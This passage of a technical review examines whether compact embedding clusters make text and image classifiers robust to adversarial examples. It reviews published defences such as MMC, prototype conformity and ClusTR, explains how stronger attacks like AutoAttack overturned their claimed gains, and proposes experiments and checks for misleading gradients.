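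Robustness did not keep improving beyond four prototypes, which is a reason to avoid using very few but not to use as many as possible. From four upwards, the number can depend on how many patterns the explanations need to show. The result might not hold for datasets with many more than nine classes.

### Why a high clustering weight might reduce robustness

Sourati and colleagues suggest that strong clustering reduces the diversity of embeddings. Their argument is mainly about accuracy, because an encoder that removes differences between texts may remove information it needs to classify them. It would also explain attack success only if tighter clustering left correctly classified texts closer to the decision boundary, measured in changes to the input. This can happen if the encoder becomes much steeper between classes, as the previous section showed.

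The study contains little direct evidence for this explanation. Its published spread figures don't show whether the clusters became tighter, and it doesn't measure how sharply the encoder's output changes with its input.

Merged classes are another possible cause. If the label-free clustering term keeps sports and business articles around the same prototype, the final layer must separate them by small differences in their distances to the other prototypes, and a few changed words could reverse those differences. A shortage of prototypes is unlikely to be the main cause, because Sourati and colleagues could choose up to 64 at every clustering weight. But even with 64, a text can start out nearest to a prototype surrounded by texts of another class.

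Sourati and colleagues found that the examples nearest a prototype mostly shared a class label, which is slight evidence against merging. The examples they print come from a network with 16 prototypes, but they don't state its clustering weight. If the weight was 0 or 0.9, this observation isn't evidence about what happens at 10.

A high clustering weight might also weaken the influence of cross-entropy. If most of each update goes into shortening distances, the network may classify a text correctly but give the right class only a small lead, which an attacker can easily remove. The clustering term competes with cross-entropy much more directly than the reverse and separation terms do, because it is the only one of the three that acts on every text. The separation term acts only on prototypes, and the reverse term involves only the sample nearest to each prototype. These two terms did no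 clear harm at a weight of 10, but that does not rule out harm from a high clustering weight.

How strongly the clustering loss competes with cross-entropy depends on whether the code sums or averages each loss over a batch. The printed formulas sum cross-entropy over samples but average the clustering loss. Taken literally, with λc = 10 and the batches of 64 texts used for IMDB and DBPedia, they give each text's clustering term a weight of 10/64, or about 0.16, relative to its cross-entropy. With the batches of 256 used for AG News, the weight is about 0.04. Standard software usually averages both losses, which would make the weight 10. The released code should show which version the experiments used.

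Training length could have a similar effect. Training stopped when accuracy had failed to improve by 0.01 for four passes over the data. If strong clustering slows learning, it could trigger this rule early and leave a network whose margins are small because of too little training rather than tight clusters.

Merging seems the most likely of these causes, because it follows directly from a loss term that does not use labels and gets worse as cross-entropy loses influence. This judgement is based on the form of the loss, not on experimental results. Sourati and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for each clustering weight. If accuracy on unaltered texts fell sharply at a clustering weight of 10, merging or weak cross-entropy would become more plausible. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be how the encoder treats small changes to a text.

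### A finding that changed between versions

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from 2023, Sourati and colleagues attributed the robustness of prototype networks mostly to the reverse term of the loss, which keeps prototypes interpretable. In the final version, they found no sensitivity to that term's weight and identified the clustering weight as important instead.

The experiments changed between the early and final versions. The early version grouped attacks by whether they altered characters, words or sentences, and its training notes mention only loss weights of 0 and 0.9. The weight of 10 was probably added later, so the early experiments could not have shown its effect. The final version also added attacks aimed at the prototype networks.

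According to the early abstract, prototype networks also had a greater advantage on more complex datasets. The final results do not show this if complexity means the number of classes. Averaged over settings, encoders and attacks, prototypes lowered the success rate of aimed attacks by about 15 points on IMDB, which has the fewest classes (two), compared with 10 on AG News and 11 on DBPedia.

Changing a conclusion after better experiments is normal, but this change shows how much the findings depend on which weights and attacks the researchers try, so an independent replication would be valuable. Two later papers on prototype networks address other questions. Wei and Zhu evaluated the accuracy, explanations and settings of their 2025 text classifier, but not its resistance to attacks, and its loss has no clustering term. Saralajew and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind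 the text experiment, provided robustness guarantees for their 2025 network but did not test the effect of λc on text.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could run a first check on the existing networks, without new training. For each clustering weight, they could assign every held-out text to its nearest prototype and count how often texts with the same prototype also have the same label. If this happens much less often at λc = 10 than at 0.9, classes have merged.

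A new experiment could then compare three versions of the clustering term:

- The original term pulls each text towards the nearest prototype of any class.
- An own-class term pulls each text towards the nearest prototype of its own class.
- A capped own-class term does the same, but the code limits the clustering gradient to the size of the cross-entropy gradient at each step.

The own-class terms need prototypes with fixed classes, so the network for the original term should start with the same prototypes. All three versions should have the same encoder, distance function and number of prototypes. The researcher should adjust the weights or the training time until the three versions reach the same normalised variance on held-out texts. Otherwise, a capped network might be more robust only because its clusters are looser. If the capped version can't reach the same variance, the comparison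 should use the lowest variance that all three can reach.

The three explanations predict different results, relative to a network with λc = 0:

| Main cause | Original term | Own-class term | Capped own-class term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged classes | Less robust | No loss | No loss |
| Weak cross-entropy | Less robust | Less robust | No loss |
| Tight clusters themselves | Less robust | Less robust | Less robust |

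The loss of robustness may have more than one cause. For example, the own-class term might recover half of the lost robustness and the cap the rest. The experiment should therefore measure the size of each change, using at least five random seeds per version and several weights between 0 and 10. A control with λc = 0 and the same number of training steps would separate the effect of clustering from that of training length.

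Researchers should test each network on the same texts with the same query limit. They should report clean accuracy and robust accuracy alongside attack success rate, and include a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose word substitutions. People should check a sample of the altered texts, because changing "saint" to "street" can change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

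## Testing robustness in image classifiers

Several research teams have built image classifiers that rely on compact, well-separated clusters to resist adversarial attacks, and have reported large gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. When other researchers attacked two of these defences with stronger methods, most of the gains disappeared.

### The case for compact clusters

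Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial examples exist mainly because embeddings of different classes lie too close together. Suppose an attacker can change an image only up to a set limit, and that such changes move its embedding by at most r. If images of different classes are more than 2r apart in embedding space, some decision boundary resists every attack within the limit. The argument is sound, but r depends on how much the encoder stretches small changes, and their loss doesn't control this.

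"Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks" introduces the prototype conformity loss, which pulls each embedding towards a learned prototype of its class and pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. Applying the loss at three depths of the network gave 27.2% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, compared with 13.6% when it was applied only to the final embedding.

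Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, start from earlier evidence that robust classifiers need more training samples than ordinary ones. They keep the same images but pack each class's embeddings densely around a centre, so that every embedding has many neighbours of its own class. Their Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss replaces cross-entropy with the squared distance between an embedding and its class centre. They place the centres as far apart in angle as possible before training and keep them fixed, so the classes cannot drift together. However, a dense cluster of embeddings contains no more images than a loose one, so the network still has no examples of what lies between the training images.

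*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) introduced ClusTR, a training method that builds on the guaranteed radius from the section on small input changes. This radius grows with the margin and shrinks with the encoder's stretch, but Alfarra and colleagues train only to increase the margin. They first train an ordinary classifier, then remove its final layer and fine-tune the rest with the magnet loss. This loss pulls each embedding towards the nearest of its class's two clusters and pushes it away from the clusters of other classes.

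Yang and colleagues also mention adversarial examples as a reason to replace the softmax layer with prototypes. However, the robustness they report for convolutional prototype learning is the ability to reject images of unknown classes and to add new classes later, not resistance to images altered to cause a mistake.

The table gives the percentage accuracies that the three other teams reported on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), except in Mustafa and colleagues' tests, where the limit was 0.03.

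| Training loss | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 92.9 | 3.6 | PGD, 50 steps |
| Cross-entropy and center loss | No | 92.8 | 4.3 | PGD, 50 steps |
| Prototype conformity | No | 90.5 | 27.2 | PGD, 10 steps |
| Prototype conformity | Yes | 91.9 | 46.7 | PGD, 10 steps |
| MMC | No | 92.7 | 24.8 | PGD, 50 steps |
| MMC | Yes | 81.8 | 55.0 | PGD, 50 steps |
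| ClusTR | No | 87.3 | 47.8 | PGD, 100 steps |
| ClusTR | Yes, one-step | 91.0 | 74.0 | PGD, 100 steps |

The boldest claim here is for ClusTR without adversarial training, meaning that it was not trained on altered images. It scores 47.8%, slightly higher than the 46.2% that Alfarra and colleagues list for a fast form of adversarial training.

The center loss row is the most relevant to someone adding a clustering term to an ordinary classifier. Center loss raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that it can't make the classes compact enough because it must be balanced against cross-entropy. They also found that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.07 to cause any mistake, with or without center loss, compared with 0.17 for the MMC loss.

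### What stronger attacks found

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used in the re-test of 49 models mentioned earlier. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores. The third attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

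The next table compares the clustering defences with a network that had ordinary adversarial training. All figures are accuracies in per cent at a limit of 8/255, and a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Network | Clean | Claimed | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.2 | 32.3 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 33.9 | 0.3 |
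| MMC | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| MMC with adversarial training | 80.9 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

Without adversarial training, the MMC network had no robust accuracy. It had 110 layers, compared with 32 for the network in the first table, which may be why the claimed figures differ.

It is unclear which version of the prototype conformity network Croce and Hein tested. They don't state whether it had adversarial training, and neither its clean accuracy nor the claimed 32.3% matches the main results of Mustafa and colleagues for either version. Whichever version it was, the 0.3% that Croce and Hein measured is far below the claim.

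Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reached the same conclusion about the MMC loss using a different method. For each wrong class in turn, they changed the image to move its embedding closer to that class's centre. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% with changes to the image limited to 0.031.

The original paper by Pang and colleagues describes two attacks adapted to the defence, although Tramèr and colleagues write that it contains none. One increases the distance from the right centre. The other reduces the distance to the centre of one chosen wrong class, which is also the objective Tramèr and colleagues used. The clearest difference is that they tried all nine wrong classes. In the original tests, an attack aimed at a single class failed on 26.6% of images. If attempts on different classes succeeded independently at the same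 rate, three attempts would all fail on about 2% of images (0.266³ ≈ 0.019). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how much testing a single target can understate an attacker's chances.

### How tight clusters can mislead an attack

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples are close by, because the gradient doesn't lead to them. Clustering can cause this in at least three ways.

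**The class probabilities become too extreme.** ClusTR computes each cluster's score as −d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance from the embedding to the cluster's centre and σ² is the mean squared distance of training embeddings from their own centres. Suppose two centres are 4 units apart and an embedding lies exactly on the correct one. If σ is 1, the wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻⁸, or 0.0003. If training tightens the clusters until σ is 0.25, the probability is about e⁻¹²⁸, or 10⁻⁵⁶. That is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is then also zero, and the attack has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is still 2 units away.

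The MMC loss has a similar effect. Its ten centres all lie 10 units from the origin, so the squared distance between any two is 2 × 10² × 10/9, or about 222. This fits the class scores Tramèr and colleagues saw in the network, where the highest was near 0 and the others were near −200.

In an appendix, Croce and Hein ran PGD on the MMC network with the same step size, 100 steps and five restarts, changing only the loss that the attack maximised. With cross-entropy, accuracy under attack was 85.7%. When the attack instead reduced the gap between the right class's score and the highest other score, accuracy was 0.5%. Their scale-free loss divides that gap by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so scores of 0, −200 and −210 give the same value as 0, −2 and −2.1.

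An attack can fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. Suppose the prototypes of two classes lie at −2 and +2 on a line, and an embedding of the second class starts near +2. An attack that only maximises the distance to the right prototype can move the embedding to +5. The embedding is then 3 units from the right prototype but 7 from the wrong one, and the prediction is safer than before. The first of Pang and colleagues' two adapted attacks has this weakness.

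**The encoder is flat near the data.** A clustering loss rewards an encoder for sending all images of a class to the same point, so the embedding may hardly respond to small changes in an image. The steep encoder from the section on small input changes is an example. Its output stays at 0 for inputs up to 0, then climbs to 10 by the time the input reaches 0.1. At an input of −0.01, the gradient is exactly zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never moves. But a change of just over 0.06 would carry the embedding past the midpoint and alter the prediction. A very jagged surface has much the same effect, because each gradient is valid only over a tiny distance.

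The prototype conformity network seems to have had a problem of this third kind. Changing the attack's loss made little difference to accuracy, which was 13.8% with cross-entropy and 14.8% with the gap between scores. The step size mattered much more, with accuracy falling from 17.0% for steps of a tenth of the limit to 4.4% for steps of twice the limit. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps turn PGD into a kind of random search, which works better when the loss surface is unsuitable for following gradients.

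The original test by Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. A pixel that starts at its original value can therefore reach the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, which leaves no spare steps to correct an early mistake.

### Checks for misleading gradients

Mustafa and colleagues checked for misleading gradients using three recommended tests: attacks with many steps succeeded more often than attacks with one, white-box attacks succeeded more often than black-box ones, and raising the limit on perturbation size lowered accuracy, eventually to zero. They also attacked the full training loss, including the prototype term, but this lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%. So a network can pass all of these checks and still have almost no robustness.

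One reason is that their black-box test was weak. They created altered images on a different network, VGG-19, and tried them on their own network, which was trained without adversarial training and still classified 76.4% correctly. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. Square Attack, which queries the target directly, left 33.9% of images correctly classified in Croce and Hein's test.

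The table lists more demanding checks, with examples from tests by Pang and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and Croce and Hein.

| Check | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all class scores by a constant, which leaves predictions unchanged | The attack succeeds more often | MMC: accuracy fell from 24% to 18% |
| Replace cross-entropy with the gap between scores | Accuracy drops sharply | MMC: 85.7% to 0.5% |
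| Try several step sizes | Results differ widely | Prototype conformity: 17.0% to 4.4% |
| Increase the attacker's budget | Accuracy keeps falling | MMC: 57% to 41% to 37% as a black-box attack used more samples |
| Compare black-box search with a gradient attack | The black-box attack does better | MMC: 35.8% against 89.5% |
| Double the limit | Accuracy hardly falls | MMC with adversarial training: 53.5% to 45.1% |

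An ordinary network with the same adversarial training is a useful reference for the last check. Its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0% when the perturbation limit rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

At a perturbation limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the classifier has to give a single label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%. One defence that combined several networks reported nearly 40% at this limit, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a clear sign of misleading gradients. At a limit of 0.031, their own attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the claimed 57% to less than 5%.

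Another test, which suits prototype networks particularly well, changes an image until its embedding matches that of an unaltered image from another class. The final layer uses only the embedding, so an exact match guarantees the wrong prediction. The attack doesn't need class probabilities, so it avoids the first problem above, but a flat or jagged encoder can still hinder it.

Croce and Hein did not test ClusTR, but its published results contain several warning signs. Alfarra and colleagues ran an adapted attack that maximised the magnet loss. It lowered the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from 74.0% to 66.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.8% to 78.8% on photographs of house numbers. However, the printed formula sets this loss to zero once an embedding is close enough to its own cluster and far enough from the others. If the attack used that formula, it had no gradient to follow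 on the images that training had clustered best.

Accuracy also falls suspiciously little as the perturbation limit rises. On house numbers, accuracy under PGD was 84.8% at 8/255 and still 71.5% at 25.5/255, a limit more than three times as large. ClusTR's 66.5% on CIFAR-10 is higher than any result in Croce and Hein's table, where the best network kept 59.5% despite being larger and having extra training data. Alfarra and colleagues claim robustness only against PGD and warn that other attacks may succeed. Until someone runs stronger attacks, the ClusTR figures are weak evidence that compact clusters protect a network.

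### Compactness combined with adversarial training

The MMC network with adversarial training kept 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training. The network used for ordinary adversarial training was larger, so this comparison may slightly disadvantage the MMC loss.

Pang and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same architecture and adversarial training for both losses. Under PGD with 50 steps, the MMC network's accuracy was 55.0% and the cross-entropy network's was 53.9%. The gap was wider when both networks were trained on attacks aimed at particular classes, at 53.5% against 47.8%. Croce and Hein didn't test these cross-entropy networks, so it isn't known whether the advantage holds under a stronger attack.

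There is some reason to doubt that the MMC network is more robust than the matching cross-entropy network. Under AutoAttack, the MMC network's robust accuracy was 11.5 points lower than claimed, while the drop for networks with ordinary adversarial training was typically 3 to 5 points. If the cross-entropy network had lost 3 to 5 points, its robust accuracy would have been about 49% to 51%, higher than the MMC network's.

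Clustering could plausibly weaken adversarial training, because the training examples come from gradient attacks too. If the gradients are misleading, the network trains on images that aren't difficult to classify. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combined defences are less robust than adversarial training alone. In one extreme case, a defence with a deliberately discontinuous activation function had a reported accuracy of 50.0% after adversarial training, and their attack reduced it to 0.16%.

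Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as it did for the MMC loss, from 92.7% to 81.8%. But it raised clean accuracy for prototype conformity on CIFAR-10, from 90.5% to 91.9%, and for ClusTR, from 87.3% to 91.0%. One possible explanation is that the training attacks found few real adversarial examples, so training on their output was more like adding noise to the images. This evidence is only suggestive, because prototype conformity lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

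The ClusTR experiments also test the parts of the method separately. All figures are for CIFAR-10 and come from 100-step PGD, so the same doubts apply.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet loss from a random start | 83.1 | 22.5 |
| Magnet loss after ordinary training (ClusTR) | 87.3 | 47.8 |
| One-step adversarial training alone | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| ClusTR with one-step adversarial training | 91.0 | 74.0 |

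The first two rows use the same clustering loss, yet robust accuracy more than doubles between them, so the PGD figures depend on more than the loss. The starting point may change how tight the clusters become, how steep the encoder is, or only how well the attack works. Alfarra and colleagues found larger guaranteed radii with the ordinary start, but only for a tiny network on artificial data, where they could estimate the stretch closely.

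The combination worked better for Mao and colleagues, who added a triplet loss to adversarial training in 2019. A triplet loss pulls an embedding towards one from the same class and away from one from another class. Their network kept 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, but its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The gain is modest and may not come from the triplet loss, because different teams trained the two networks. Another team reached 53.4% with adversarial training on a wider network and no clustering term.

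Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, instead scale every embedding to the same length, placing them all on a sphere. They added this step to five kinds of adversarial training and report consistent gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with little extra computation. A fixed length prevents the shrinking described earlier but does not by itself pull the embeddings of a class together, so these gains are little evidence of how spread within a class affects robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two training terms that act on the angles between vectors, which the 2020 method did not use.

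It is also hard to tell how much clustering contributes to robustness in newer work, including the classifier that Emmanouilidis and colleagues built on an adversarially trained encoder in 2026. To isolate the effect of clustering, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the clustering term, using equally strong training attacks, and then test both versions with AutoAttack and an adapted attack.

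### Collapsed clusters under attack

Neural collapse provides a test of compactness that doesn't depend on any particular clustering loss. Papyan and colleagues, who first described it, suggested that it helps networks resist adversarial examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) by attacking networks whose training embeddings had collapsed.

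They trained the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG11 for 400 passes over CIFAR-10, continuing well after the networks classified every training image correctly. They then attacked the training images using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and repeated the experiment on other datasets and with smaller limits.

In the networks with standard training, the attack changed every correct prediction to a wrong one. The embeddings of the altered images no longer clustered by their true class. But when Su and colleagues grouped them by their new predicted class, the mean of each group pointed in almost the same direction as that class's original mean. The attack had moved the embeddings most of the way from one cluster to another, across an angle of about 96 degrees. Random noise of a similar size left the clusters almost intact, so stability under noise is not evidence that a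 network can withstand an attack.

They also ran a targeted attack, which altered images of each class to make the network classify them as the next class on the list. It succeeded on every image. The altered images again landed near the target clusters, but they were more scattered than unaltered images and their distances from the common centre varied.

Collapse therefore does not guarantee robustness. The result is especially strong evidence of this because it concerns training images, where the clusters are tightest. Su and colleagues found that collapse did not extend to test images.

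With adversarial training, by contrast, once the networks classified both the original and the altered training images correctly, both sets of embeddings collapsed around the same class means, though the altered images were somewhat more scattered. A classifier that chose the nearest class mean was also robust to the altered training images. On test images, however, these networks were even further from collapse than those with standard training, which is another reason to measure spread on held-out data.

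Su and colleagues then tried TRADES, another form of robust training. It applies cross-entropy to the original images and adds a penalty when the predictions for an original image and its altered version differ. Training drove both parts of the loss towards zero, so the networks fitted the training data well. Yet the measure of within-class spread stayed about ten times higher than after adversarial training, and the class means never became evenly spaced.

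Collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness either. Croce and Hein's tests support this, although they used different networks. A TRADES network kept 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture. This doesn't mean looser clusters are better, because other details of training also matter. The wider network mentioned above reached 53.4% with adversarial training.

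In the early layers of the standard networks, unlike in the final embedding, altered images clustered about as well as unaltered ones. Classifiers that Su and colleagues built from the class means in those layers correctly labelled about 40% of the altered images, even though the full network got all of them wrong. That figure probably overstates the classifiers' robustness, because the attack targeted the full network's output. An attack aimed at an early layer would probably do more damage.

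Robust networks can also group related classes together, a kind of clustering unrelated to how tight each class is. Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, approximated networks by linear ones and compared the weights that connect the input to each class's score. In robust networks, related classes had similar weights and formed groups that followed the natural hierarchy of the classes, such as animals and vehicles. Networks with standard training did not show this pattern, but even a purely linear classifier did after adversarial training.

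This clustering brings related classes closer together, whereas a clustering loss brings samples of the same class closer together. The finding also shows only that robustness leads to clustering. ClusTR began from a similar observation, that adversarially trained networks group images in ways that make sense to people, and Alfarra and colleagues hoped that clustering would also make networks more robust. The closest test of that idea is the MMC loss, which produced compact clusters but no robust accuracy when used without adversarial training.
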